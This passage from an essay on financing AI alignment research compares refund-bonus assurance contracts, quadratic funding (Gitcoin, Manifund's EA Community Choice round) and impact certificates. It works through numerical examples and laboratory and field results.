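When the pledges exactly reach the target C, a donor who slightly lowered a pledge of x would make the campaign fail and collect about (x / C) × B instead of v − x, where v is the project's value to that donor. No donor gains by doing this if each pledge is at most v × C / (C + B). All the donors can meet this condition and still reach the target only if the bonus pool B is no larger than V − C, where V is the project's total value to all of them. With a larger pool, at least one donor would always prefer the campaign to fail, so there is no equilibrium.

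The steady project is worth $120,000 to the four donors and costs $100,000, so the largest workable pool is $20,000. With exactly that pool, the only equilibrium is for each donor to pledge five-sixths of what the project is worth to them. The largest pays $50,000 and the smallest about $8,300. Without a bonus, the smallest donor could pledge nothing and leave the others to pay. In *The provision point mechanism with reward money*, an earlier version of the idea, Zubrickas showed that one particular pool size always produces pledges proportional to each donor's value. But to choose the right size, the organiser has to know the project's total value, and donors have reasons to hide what it is worth to them.

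### Fifty donors and the long shot

Suppose 50 donors would each value a successful proof at $120,000, or $6 million in total, and their estimates of its chances are split in the same proportions as the five experts' estimates.

| Donors | Their estimate of the chance of success | What the attempt is worth to each | A third of that | Most that each would pledge with a $20,000 bonus pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
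| 10 | 20% | $24,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 2% | $2,400 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 30 | 1% | $1,200 | $400 | $1,000 |

The attempt is worth $300,000 to the group. Equal shares of $2,000 would not fund it, because 30 donors would refuse and the other 20 would raise only $40,000. If everyone pledges a third of what the attempt is worth to them, the pledges total exactly $100,000, of which the ten optimists provide $80,000. The organiser could also ask ten people for $10,000 each, but would need to know that there are ten optimists. If there were only nine, the campaign would fail and the organiser would owe all nine a bonus.

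The bonus pool would have to be $200,000, twice the cost of the research, to make the one-third split the only equilibrium. A $20,000 pool is enough to rule out failure in theory, but it leaves many ways to divide the cost, including one where the ten optimists pay everything.

An assurance contract that works well leads to the same funding decision as averaging the experts' estimates, because it funds a project when its total value to the donors exceeds its cost. It also discourages exaggeration, because an optimist who really believed the chance of success was 3 percent would value the attempt at $3,600, and could not pretend to believe it was 20 percent without risking their own money.

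Mistaken optimism is still a problem. Suppose the true chance of success is 1 percent, so the attempt is worth only $60,000, and each donor has a one in twenty chance of wrongly believing the figure is 20 percent. There is a 72 percent chance that at least two of the 50 donors make this mistake, which is enough for the group to value the attempt at more than it costs. The campaign would often fail anyway, because with only two optimists the others would have to pledge nearly everything the attempt was worth to them. The optimists could cover the full cost themselves only if there were at least five of them, which happens 10 percent of the time.

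### What happened in the laboratory

The first experiment on these proportional bonuses, reported by Cason and Zubrickas (2017) in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, found that people responded to the bonuses as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, interpreted the same results as showing no significant improvement over plain refunds, except in some special conditions. But in their own tests, with 222 students in groups of five to seven, they found a benefit from a fixed bonus, which went to students who had offered at least a set minimum if their group failed to fund a project. Groups promised this payment funded more of the projects on offer.

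Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses*, then tested bonuses in a setting closer to a crowdfunding site and found that they raised success rates when several projects competed for money.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the timing of bonuses. In each round, groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each of two projects, and could see pledges as they came in. Each student knew only what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. The last column of the table shows the bonuses averaged over successes and failures, scaled up to a $100,000 campaign.

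| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per $100,000 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 29% of the target | $0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 10% | $7,100 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 17% | $4,300 |
| 10% of pledges made in the first minute | 49% | 19% | $2,900 |

A 20 percent bonus clearly helped, while a 10 percent bonus did little. The difference between the two 20 percent schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost much less. In campaigns that failed, about one student in five pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with one in twelve when there was a 20 percent bonus.

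When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited until the last few seconds, which caused some campaigns to fail. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) call this a race condition in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*. If the bonus is the same whenever donors pledge, they do best to wait and see what others do. The paper proposes formulas that pay more for earlier pledges, and the first-minute rule is a simple version of this. Still, success rates fell over the rounds in every version of the experiment, because students increasingly left their pledges until the end. Donors who used such a platform regularly might learn to do the same.

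Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution in August 2026 that refund bonuses "work" in the laboratory. That is fair for the problem he tested, but every project in the 2021 experiment was worth more than it cost, on average twice as much, so the experiment could not test whether bonuses also lead people to fund bad projects. The stakes were also small, since a successful project was worth between 40 cents and $2 to each student.

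The latest experiment tests the bonus on purchases instead of donations. A developer may need several neighbouring owners to sell, and each has a reason to hold out for more money. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas offered owners who agreed to sell a bonus, payable if too few of the others agreed. In the second half of the sessions, sales were 35 percent higher than without the bonus, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

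### Outside the laboratory

Plain assurance contracts are very common. *Two Novel Mechanisms for Funding and Discovering Public Goods*, a set of notes on a talk, puts Kickstarter's success rate at 37 percent. But most Kickstarter backers are buying a product, which gives them a reason to pay that research donors don't have. Chandra and colleagues report that 44 percent of campaigns for civic projects such as parks reach their target.

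These figures are weak evidence of how much refund bonuses would help, because campaigns fail for different reasons. Chandra and colleagues point out that people may not value the project enough, those who would value it may not have heard of it, or they may be free riding. A refund bonus helps only with free riding and with the fear that others won't pledge. For projects that too few people have heard of, Chandra and colleagues propose a second bonus for donors who bring in others, which the organiser would also pay only if the campaign failed. Researchers with no connections in the field are especially likely to have this problem.

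Refund bonuses have rarely been tried outside laboratory experiments. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok was still looking for a crowdfunding company willing to run a field experiment. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a forum post, lists AI safety among the public goods that bonuses could fund, but notes that nobody was using bonuses at the time. The real campaigns since then have been very small.

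After their laboratory tests, Liu and colleagues ran a pilot with real donors. They asked people to pay a farmer to delay mowing a ten-acre hayfield so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could nest there. They promised some donors a payment if the campaign failed. The results were encouraging, but too few people took part to support a firm conclusion.

In AI safety, the nearest thing to an assurance contract is the minimum that applicants set on Manifund. If offers don't reach the minimum by the deadline, the project doesn't go ahead and donors keep their money but receive no refund bonus. Applicants also set a larger goal, but once the minimum is met, a donor is in the same position as any other donor to a public good.

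### What reaching the target shows

The contract works best when a project has a real minimum cost, such as a researcher's salary for the time it takes to attempt a proof, and works badly when donors can choose between a smaller and a larger version. In an example adapted from Bagnoli and Lipman, two neighbours each value one streetlight at $1,000 and a second at $700. One light costs $1,000 and two cost $2,300. Two lights are worth having, but paying for them requires at least one neighbour to pledge more than $1,000. That neighbour can cut their pledge by $1,000 and lose only the second light, which is worth $700 to them. Raising money for each light in a separate round solves this. A research team that could use anything from $50,000 to $500,000 would also have to raise money in separate rounds, or use the S-process, which was designed for such projects.

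Refunds may also matter less when partial funding is useful. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) tested a game in which every contribution did some good and reaching a threshold brought an extra benefit. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly.

Meeting a funding target is a weaker sign of success for research than for construction. In Tabarrok's example, everyone knows that a six-foot dike will stop the flood. If donors raise $100,000 for the long shot, it will probably still fail, and the contract won't refund them. The contract protects an optimist who pledged $8,000 against underfunding, but not against a bad idea or an idle researcher. Donors could reduce that risk by first running a $20,000 campaign for a test that might expose a fatal flaw.

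An assurance contract also does nothing to stop harmful projects. People who think a project is dangerous can refuse to pledge, but they can't reduce what others give.

Refund bonuses could lead people to pledge more than they think a project is worth. A pessimist who values the high-risk project at $1,200 might pledge $2,000 in the hope of a bonus, and then have to pay if the campaign succeeds. When someone at the Foresight Institute talk asked about projects that get funded only because people want the bonus, Tabarrok agreed that this could happen and said it needed study.

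### Who would pay the bonus

In Tabarrok's model, the organiser is an entrepreneur who pays the bonus if the contract fails and profits if it succeeds. An independent researcher usually has no such profit to offset the risk. In the 2021 experiment, a third of the campaigns with an early bonus failed, and each failure cost the equivalent of about $13,000 on a $100,000 project, a loss that few people seeking a year's salary could risk.

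Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that a refund bonus paid by the organiser can signal quality, because an entrepreneur with a weak project is more likely to owe it. In their experiment, entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with a bonus more than three times as often as those without. The signal is less useful for research, because the organiser owes the bonus when too few donors contribute, whether or not the idea is good. Offering a bonus is therefore riskier for a researcher whose long shot divides experts than for one with a popular, steady project, even if the long shot is the better idea.

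A foundation could pay the bonuses instead, much as some already promise matching donations. If the laboratory results carried over, early bonuses would cost it an average of $4,300 per campaign and raise the success rate by about 23 percentage points. That works out to around $18,000 for each additional $100,000 project that reached its target. Some of the pledges would probably be money that donors would otherwise have given to other researchers.

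The foundation would also be tempted to rescue failing campaigns. If it had promised a $20,000 bonus pool and pledges stopped at $85,000, adding the missing $15,000 would cost it less than paying the bonuses. Donors who expected this could stop at $80,000, and the bonus pool would turn into an ordinary grant.

### Are there enough donors who can judge?

*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* corrects a step in Tabarrok's paper and concludes that, when some donors may not value the project at all, the money an organiser can expect to raise grows only with the square root of the number of donors. People sign mainly because their signature might decide the outcome, and that becomes less likely as the crowd grows. The chance that the number of signers exactly equals the threshold is 8 percent with 100 donors and a threshold of 50, and 4 percent with 400 donors and a threshold of 200.

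If 100 donors each value a project at between $0 and $6,000, for a total of about $300,000, the organiser can expect to raise only about $12,000 after paying bonuses. With 400 such donors, who value the project at $1.2 million in total, the organiser can expect about $24,000. One commenter, who had co-written a paper on these contracts, concluded that "you still need a benefactor". The calculation assumes that donors care only about their own benefit. People who give to alignment research usually care about the benefit to everyone, so they would probably give more.

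A few wealthy donors who know one another are in a better position. If five foundations each valued the proof at $1.2 million, the one that gave it a 20 percent chance of success would value the attempt at $240,000 and could pay the whole $100,000 without any contract. The four donors to the steady project do need a contract, because none of them would pay alone. But they could agree on their shares in a phone call, and then a plain threshold would be enough. Manifund's regrantors all thought Timaeus and Apollo deserved money but were unsure whose budget it should come from. Each could likewise have pledged a share on condition that the others made up the rest.

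## Quadratic funding

In quadratic funding, a sponsor provides a matching pool and a formula divides it according to other people's donations, so the sponsor does not have to know which projects are good. Buterin and colleagues proposed the formula, and Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, has run funding rounds with it since 2019.

### The formula

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If its donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project's funding F is:

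F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Donations make up part of F, and the matching pool pays the rest. Suppose ten enthusiasts give the long shot $100 each, and forty people give the steady project $25 each.

| | Long shot | Steady project |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Sum of the square roots | 10 × 10 = 100 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| The project receives | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Paid by the matching pool | $9,000 | $39,000 |

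When all donors give the same amount, the project receives their total multiplied by the number of donors, so a project with one donor receives only that donor's money. Pasquini (2020) points out in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the match comes entirely from pairs of donors. Each pair of $100 donors adds $200 to the match, so a long-shot project with ten such donors has 45 pairs and receives a $9,000 match.

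### Why it should fund the right amount

The proof takes three steps. S stands for the sum of the square roots.

1. If a donor who has given c adds one more dollar, the project's funding rises by about S/√c dollars. For the long shot's donors that is 100/10, or $10. For the steady project's donors it is 200/5, or $40.
2. Donors keep giving until another dollar would bring them only a dollar's worth of benefit. If each extra dollar of project funding is worth v to a donor, they stop when v × S/√c = 1, which means that v = √c/S.
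3. Adding up v for all the donors gives S/S, which is 1.

Donors stop giving when funding reaches the efficient level, where one more dollar would bring exactly one dollar of total benefit. Each donor considers only their own benefit, and the match makes up for the benefit to others.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Donors know what the project is worth to them.
- They act alone, under one name each, and care only about their own benefit.
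- They have enough cash to give as much as they want to.
- The pool covers the whole match, and donors ignore what that costs.
- Each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before.

The last assumption fails for a project that needs $100,000 to achieve anything. Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an assurance contract and letting donors change their gifts until the deadline.

### Why small budgets matter

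In theory, the formula does not favour popular projects. Step 2 implies that a donor who values extra funding four times as much as another should give sixteen times as much. Ten equally keen donors could bring the long shot to $100,000 by giving $1,000 each, and forty could bring the steady project to the same total by giving $62.50 each.

Quadratic funding could even draw larger gifts from the optimists without anyone having to identify them beforehand. In the assurance contract example, fifty donors each valued a successful proof at $120,000 but disagreed about its chances. If they gave in proportion to the square of what the attempt was worth to them, the ten optimists would give $640 each, the ten who put the chance at 2 percent would give $6.40 each, and the thirty pessimists would give $1.60 each. That comes to about $6,500, and the pool would add $93,500. An assurance contract might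 have needed $8,000 from each optimist.

Few donors in these rounds can increase their gifts sixteenfold. The enthusiasts in the first example would have needed to give $400 each, instead of $100, for the long shot to receive as much as the steady project. If they have only $100 to spare, the formula treats them as if they cared less.

A donor with a fixed budget also has more influence if they spread it out. Giving $100 to one project adds 10 to its sum of square roots, while giving $4 to each of 25 projects adds 2 to each, or 50 in total. An expert who gives only to the one project they know well therefore has a fifth of the influence of a casual donor who gives the same amount across all 25. Pasquini found that Gitcoin's donors tended to give very small amounts to many projects.

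### When the pool runs out

The match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. If eighty people instead of forty each gave $25 to the steady project, its match would rise from $39,000 to $158,000. Matches that grow this fast would eventually exceed any sponsor's budget, so Gitcoin pays every project the same fraction of its calculated match.

Pasquini studied two Gitcoin rounds in late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In less than four days, donations in the main categories qualified for more matching money than the pool held. After that, projects competed for a fixed sum. One round's pool then grew by 25 percent, but donations already qualified for so much matching money that the increase made almost no difference, and donors did not give more.

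Suppose the pool is $24,000, half the matching funds the two projects qualify for. The long shot gets $4,500 and the steady project gets $19,500. If the steady project attracts forty more donors, the long shot's match falls to about $1,300, even though its own support hasn't changed.

Buterin and colleagues argue that a limited pool is still divided roughly well, because all projects lose in the same proportion. But Pasquini calculates that projects with many equal donors lose more than those that rely on a few large gifts, and that this error grows as the pool shrinks relative to the matches.

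### Fake donors, friends and popularity

A researcher who gives $1,000 to their own project gets no match. If they split the money evenly between ten false names, they get the same $9,000 match as ten real donors giving $100 each. With a hundred names giving $10 each, the match is $99,000. Buterin and colleagues think the system cannot work at all without some control over false identities.

Real people can also collude to exploit the formula. In an example from the same paper, 100 people each put $1,000 into a shared project, and the pool is so short of money that the project receives only a tenth of what the formula assigns. That is still $1 million, or $10,000 for each member. But a member who secretly kept their $1,000 would still receive $9,801, leaving them $801 better off. Large conspiracies should therefore fall apart unless the members can check on one another.

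Two people can easily check on each other. If the long shot's researcher and the leader of a similar project swap gifts of $25, each project's full match rises by $1,000. Pasquini calls this reciprocal backing and shows that it can be profitable even when the pool is limited. Gitcoin project teams reciprocated at least 20% of the gifts their projects received from other project teams. Some of these teams may have admired each other's work, and in alignment research, where many people know one another, it would be hard to tell such gifts from traded ones.

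Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the quadratic funding formula gives projects too much when donors care about one another's benefit as well as their own, even if nobody is cheating. In their example, one project benefits two people, and another benefits one person whose many friends donate for that person's sake. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share of a limited pool approaches 100 percent.

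Donors to alignment research usually care about everybody's benefit. If every donor counted a project's whole benefit to the world, quadratic funding would count that benefit again for each new supporter. A project with forty supporters would keep attracting money until another dollar did only a quarter as much good as a dollar given to a project with ten. A project's funding would therefore depend as much on how well known it was as on how useful it was.

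Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds. Six of them complained that the formula rewarded the most popular projects too much, and many called it "a popularity contest". One said that donors pick projects they already know or have some connection to. Another thought that the problem corrects itself, because a team that attracts votes once or twice and then delivers nothing will lose its support. That may work for software, which people can soon try, but it would not help donors judge high-risk research, which will probably produce no results even if it was a good idea.

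### Attempts to repair it

Platforms now check donors' identities and limit how much any project can win. Giveth, a donation platform, ran a $200,000 round for developer tools in October 2025. It matched gifts only from donors who had collected enough evidence that they were real people, ignored gifts of $1 or less, and let no project take more than 5 percent of the pool.

Giveth also used a formula that Miller and colleagues had designed for Gitcoin, which gives less weight to donors who resemble one another. The formula sorts donors into groups. Each pair of groups adds to a project's match only if the project has support from a donor in the first group but not the second, and from a donor in the second but not the first. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to.

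This change would sharply reduce the long shot's match. If its ten enthusiasts gave to nothing else, they would all be in one group, and the match would fall from $9,000 to zero. If each also gave $100 to a separate project that none of the others supported, the match would be $4,500. If five of them gave the second $100 to one project and five to another, the match would be only $500. One of the round managers noted that people who independently reach the same conclusion "start getting penalized". When only a few specialists can understand a proposal, they are likely to support many of the same projects, so the formula would discount the people best able to judge it.

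Quadratic funding could also be modified to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. Suppose ten enthusiasts give $100 each to a project that others think is harmful, and five opponents pay $100 each against it. The square roots of the opponents' payments are subtracted, so the sum falls from 100 to 50 and the project receives $2,500 instead of $10,000. Neither an assurance contract nor the S-process lets opponents cancel other people's support like this. But when the pool is limited, supporters of one project could also gain by paying against its rivals, and strange but harmless long shots would be easy targets.

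### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin's first matching pool, in 2019, held $25,000 from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It drew another $13,000 from 200 donors, according to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history written for Gitcoin's stewards with the help of an AI system. Cryptocurrency companies and investors became the main sponsors from late 2020, and by November 2021 the fund held about $15 million. Gitcoin listed six reasons sponsors gave, of which only one was charity and another was to prove that Ethereum could fund public goods.

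The quadratic funding formula divided Gitcoin's matching money unevenly. In the twelfth round, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5 percent of a $1 million pool. Only 10 of 758 projects reached the cap, but it moved about $414,000 to the others. Without it, those ten would have received more than half of the pool.

Gitcoin's rounds since late 2023 are the best evidence about the discount for similar donors. By the time of the 2025 study, 32 of 38 rounds had used the new formula or a mixture of it and the old one, and had given out about $4 million. Managers could choose between the formulas, which suggests they preferred the new one. All eight managers interviewed thought it divided money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Under the old formula, a dollar could sometimes attract $100 of match, which excited donors and encouraged projects to advertise.

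Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups, who cared about one another to different degrees. The new formula did at least as well as the old one throughout. But the simulation had a single project and no limit on the match, so it left out the competition for a fixed pool that had caused most of the complaints. The study also did not compare what the funded projects achieved. In a Gitcoin DAO budget discussion, a former leader of Gitcoin credited quadratic funding with "$70m in outcomes" but did not explain how he counted them.

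Gitcoin is now moving away from large open rounds. Early in 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing them with smaller campaigns on technologies for defence and resilience. Organisers, possibly helped by a council of experts, would select projects in advance and pay them as they reached milestones. One commenter estimated that the draft set aside only $150,000 for matching, compared with more than $1 million for running the organisation.

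By July, Gitcoin's plans had changed again. Gitcoin DAO (2026) described an app to help people find local shops, events and volunteer work, and asked for about $1.2 million to run the organisation for the rest of the year. It intends to keep using quadratic funding for people outside cryptocurrency, and planned a funding round for October. The matching pool still held $10.2 million in July, but MathildaDV (2026) said in *Q2 2026 Budget Report* that the money would go towards jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces instead of mainly towards open-source software.

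### EA Community Choice

The closest test of quadratic funding in AI safety was part of a wider experiment. In August 2024, Manifund (2024) announced a $200,000 round, paid for by an anonymous donor, for projects that help the effective altruism (EA) community. Half the money went to community members to give away, and the other half was the matching pool.

Anyone in the community could claim $100, and people who had been more active could claim up to $800. For example, running a local group, volunteering at a conference or working full time for an EA organisation each added $100. People could give to their own projects if they said so publicly.

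According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, 340 people took part in the round, which included 79 projects. Manifund paid $99,230 in matching money to 54 projects. Four of them received 64 percent of the money, while the median project received about $480.

| Project | What it does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the discussion forum LessWrong | $24,628 |
| Act I | Studies how AI models behave in group chats with people and other models | $14,830 |
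| Connect For Animals | Runs a platform for people who want to end factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | Teaches young people about factory farming | $10,071 |
| MATS | Trains new alignment researchers | $1,501 |
| WhiteBox Research | Runs a fellowship in interpretability | $575 |

MATS and WhiteBox together received about 2 percent of the match. This is weak evidence about how a crowd would judge alignment research, because the round was for community projects. MATS also had larger funders, which may have led donors to give elsewhere. Manifund suggested that donors reward projects for the value they had already provided, so a new research idea would have been at a disadvantage even if donors understood it.

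Act I shows that a crowd can support an unusual AI project. Its members talk to AI models in the chat channels they already use, so supporters can see what they are funding and join in. Few people could understand or join an attempt to prove a theorem about deceptive models.

The fixed budgets also removed part of the rationale for quadratic funding, which assumes that people show how much they value a project by how much of their own money they give to it. Most of the money in this round was a gift that participants could only donate, so they could show only which projects they preferred to others. One couple with $600 spread it over 17 projects, partly to attract more matching funds.

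There is little evidence of what the round achieved. Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (late 2024) promised a write-up "someday". Manifund had offered to run a similar round for technical AI safety if a donor wanted one.

### Could a vote find the long shot?

A broad quadratic funding round probably could not identify a technical long shot. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and only ten of them can judge the long shot. Those ten give it $100 each, while 300 others give $10 each to a training programme they have heard of. The formula assigns the long shot a match of $9,000 and the programme one of $897,000. If the two projects split a $100,000 pool in proportion to these matches, the long shot gets about $1,000. It makes little sense for the other donors to spend a day studying a proof proposal before giving $10.

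A sponsor could invite only experts. That would almost eliminate fake identities, and more of the donors would be able to judge the work. But experts can still disagree. Suppose fifty of them have $1,000 each and the matching pool is $300,000. The ten optimists give everything to the long shot, and the other forty spread their money evenly over nine steady projects.

| | Donations | Match | Total |
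|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $10,000 | About $16,400 | About $26,400 |
| Each steady project | About $4,400 | About $31,500 | About $36,000 |

The long shot does much better than it did with the crowd, and could pay for the $20,000 first test. But each project needs $100,000, so none of the ten has enough to finish. If the sponsor removed the project with the least money and reran the formula, the long shot would be removed first. In the earlier S-process example, $300,000 fully funded the long shot and two steady projects.

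The sponsor could also divide the $300,000 equally among the fifty experts as regranting budgets. Each would have $6,000 to add to their own $1,000, so the ten optimists could give the long shot $70,000. Quadratic funding gives it less because the other experts gain influence by spreading their money across projects, while the optimists concentrate theirs.

The experts in a round would also know one another, which makes it easier to swap favours. Miller and colleagues suggest that a company using their formula could group people by department. An alignment funder could group experts by employer or research approach, and give more matching funds to projects with support from several groups. This might identify high-risk projects that appeal to rival schools of thought, but it would not help a project that only one school believes in.

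Quadratic funding suits shared research tools better. Many alignment researchers use software such as SAE Lens, and most can tell from their own work how much it helps them without understanding how it works. Each might give $25 towards maintaining it, although none would pay an engineer's salary alone.

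## Impact certificates and payment after results

A funder who pays only for finished work does not have to guess whether a high-risk $100,000 project will lead to a proof, but someone else has to fund the project first and risk losing the money. Impact certificates are meant to attract investors who will do that in the hope of a profit.

### The life of a certificate

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed certificates that work roughly like shares in a company, and Manifund grew out of an attempt to build a market for them. Manifund's *Impact certificates* sets out four steps:

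1. A researcher proposes a project and names the minimum it needs.
2. Investors bid for shares in the certificate, each stating how much they would pay and what they think the whole project is worth. If the bids don't reach the minimum, the project doesn't go ahead.
3. The researcher does the work, and investors can trade their shares as they learn how it is going.
4. Afterwards, a retroactive funder decides what the results were worth and offers to buy the shares.

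In Manifund's example, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a pandemic-forecasting project. The forecasts turn out to help hospitals, a foundation values the project at $18,000, and the investor sells that half for $9,000.

The foundation gets the credit for the high-risk project, but if it succeeds, other mathematicians will still admire the person who found the proof. One suggestion is to sell only the credit for funding the work. Either way, few people outside philanthropy have a use for the shares, so investors will buy them only if they expect a retroactive funder to buy them later.

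The funder has less to assess, because only about one in twenty long shots will succeed if each has a 5 percent chance. It can also benefit from what investors know. In the earlier batch of 100 risky proposals, one had a 20 percent chance of success and the rest had a 1 percent chance. A funder who picked among them at random would spend about $8.4 million for each success, more than the $6 million a success is worth. An investor with the judgment of the regrantor who had supervised the applicant would spend about $1.4 million. Any price per success between $1.4 million and $6 million would leave both the investor and the funder better off. The funder would not need to know which investors had inside knowledge, because those without it would tend to lose money.

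### How large the later payment has to be

Investors break even, on average, if a successful project's certificate sells for

P = C / (s × p × q)

C is the project's cost, s is the share of the certificate that the investors get for covering that cost, p is the chance of success, and q is the chance that the retroactive funder pays as expected.

| | Steady project (80% chance) | Long shot (5% chance) | Long shot (20% chance) |
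|---|---|---|---|
| Investors get all the shares and payment is certain | $125,000 | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Investors get all the shares and payment is 75% likely | $167,000 | $2.7 million | $667,000 |
| Investors get half the shares and payment is certain | $250,000 | $4 million | $1 million |
| What a success is worth | $150,000 | $6 million | $6 million |

If the retroactive funder can pay at most $500,000, four of the five experts would refuse to invest in the long shot, and the fifth, the optimist, would only break even. The steady project needs $125,000, so investors will tend to choose steady projects when the budget for later payments is small.

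Doubts about whether the funder will pay have the opposite effect. The steady project's results are worth only $25,000 more than the break-even price, so investors would lose money if the chance of payment fell below 83 percent, even if any payment were for the full value. The long shot could still attract an investor who saw a 5 percent chance of success and a one in three chance that the funder would then pay $6 million. Delay also raises the break-even price, by a third if investors must wait three years and could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere.

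A funder might prefer to set aside a fixed sum. Suppose investors put a total of $2 million into twenty projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and the funder promises to divide $2 million among any that succeed. All twenty projects have a 36 percent chance of failing, in which case the funder pays nothing, so investors get back only 64 cents on the dollar on average. The funder would have to offer about $3.1 million for them to break even. If the funder instead promises $2 million for each success, investors break even on average, but there is a 26 percent chance that the funder owes $4 million or more, which would be a year's giving for a small fund like the Transformative AI Fund.

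### Who keeps the surplus

Investors also need to know how the funder will price a success. A funder that pays the full value of the results is no better off than if it had kept its money. When Manifund launched a certificate market in 2024, a commenter gave the example of a project that costs $1 and is worth $10. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and has $9 left for other work. If it pays the full value afterwards, that $9 goes to the investors, or to the founder if the founder kept the shares.

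Large rewards for founders might draw talented people into the field, but they could also make existing work much more expensive. For example, a foundation might value an excellent alignment researcher's work at $10 million a year when the researcher is happy to do it for an ordinary salary.

The funders in the 2024 market agreed to consider a cheaper rule, which was to pay the grant they would have given beforehand divided by the chance of success they would have assigned. For example, a funder who would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50 percent chance of going well would pay $40,000 after it went well. A funder who had put the long shot's chance at 5 percent would pay $2 million for the proof. Under this rule, investors break even on average if the funder's estimate was right, and profit on average only if the true chance was higher.

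The rule is unclear for projects that the funder would have turned down. A funder who gave the long shot a 1 percent chance would have refused to pay $100,000 for it, because $100,000 divided by 1 percent is $10 million, which is more than the proof is worth. Scott Alexander, whose ACX Grants programme supplied the projects for the 2024 market, reconsidered the rule when the time came to apply it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he called it "meaningless/underspecified", because the evaluators would be judging projects that already had a track record. He considered presenting the projects to evaluators as new proposals, but couldn't see how to do it.

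### Projects that could do harm

Investors can lose only what they paid for their shares. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out that the certificate of a disastrous project is worth zero, the same as that of a project that achieved nothing. The price of a certificate can therefore be high even when everybody expects the project to do more harm than good.

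Suppose a $100,000 project has a 10 percent chance of producing results worth $6 million and a 10 percent chance of doing $20 million of damage. On average, it does $1.4 million more damage than good. But if a retroactive funder will pay $2 million for a success, an investor who funds the project gets back $200,000 on average, twice the investment. A harmless project with a 5 percent chance of success would return only $100,000 on average, so a profit-seeking investor would choose the harmful one.

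In AI safety, a harmful project might spread dangerous information, run a risky experiment on a model, or intensify the race between companies. Ordinary grants can already fund such projects, because one mistaken funder is enough. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that certificates make this much worse, because a harmful project can also attract money on the chance that it turns out well.

The usual reply is that retroactive funders should pay only for projects that were good in expectation before they started. The harmful project would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, and investors who knew this would stay away. The rule has to be a pass-or-fail test. If a funder instead capped the price at the value expected beforehand, it would pay at most $300,000 for the long shot's proof, and an investor who put in $100,000 would get back $15,000 on average.

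Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would keep to the rule, because it is more complicated than buying whatever one likes and nobody can stop a careless donor from becoming a retroactive funder. The price depends on the most generous buyer, so careful funders can't bring it down. Suppose ten funders might buy the harmful project's certificate, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the project had been a good bet. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 65 percent, so the investor can still expect $130,000 back on average for $100,000 invested.

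Hindsight makes the mistake more likely, because a gamble that succeeded tends to look sensible afterward. The rule also requires some of the forecasting that certificates were meant to avoid. It may be easier to judge whether a project is too dangerous than whether it will succeed, but people in the field still disagree about whether founding OpenAI was a good idea at the time.

Critics can't correct the price by betting against the project either. If a certificate has a 10 percent chance of being worth $1 million, it is worth $100,000 today, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average, however harmful the project is.

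One commenter suggested that investors post collateral, which a funder could destroy if the project did harm. In the example, it would take $1 million of collateral to remove the expected profit from a $100,000 investment. Few investors could post that much, and requiring it would also discourage harmless long shots if funders couldn't tell them from harmful ones. Another commenter proposed insurance, but an insurer would have to estimate the chance of a disaster beforehand and be able to pay for one.

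Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building a certificate market, replied that prizes and ordinary financial markets already reward risky work in the same way. They compared giving up on certificates to giving up on self-driving cars because somebody might tamper with a street sign. Company shareholders can also lose no more than their stake, but a donor who pays for certificates adds a new reward for risky work in areas where investors had little to gain before.

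Alexander restricted the 2024 market to address the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, the organisers would screen out projects that could do severe harm and encourage retroactive funders not to buy any that had looked dangerous beforehand.

### Eighteen small bets

In March 2023, Alexander and the forecasting site Manifold Markets ran a first trial for projects related to forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results six months later, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges then valued each project, and the organisers offered the median valuation.

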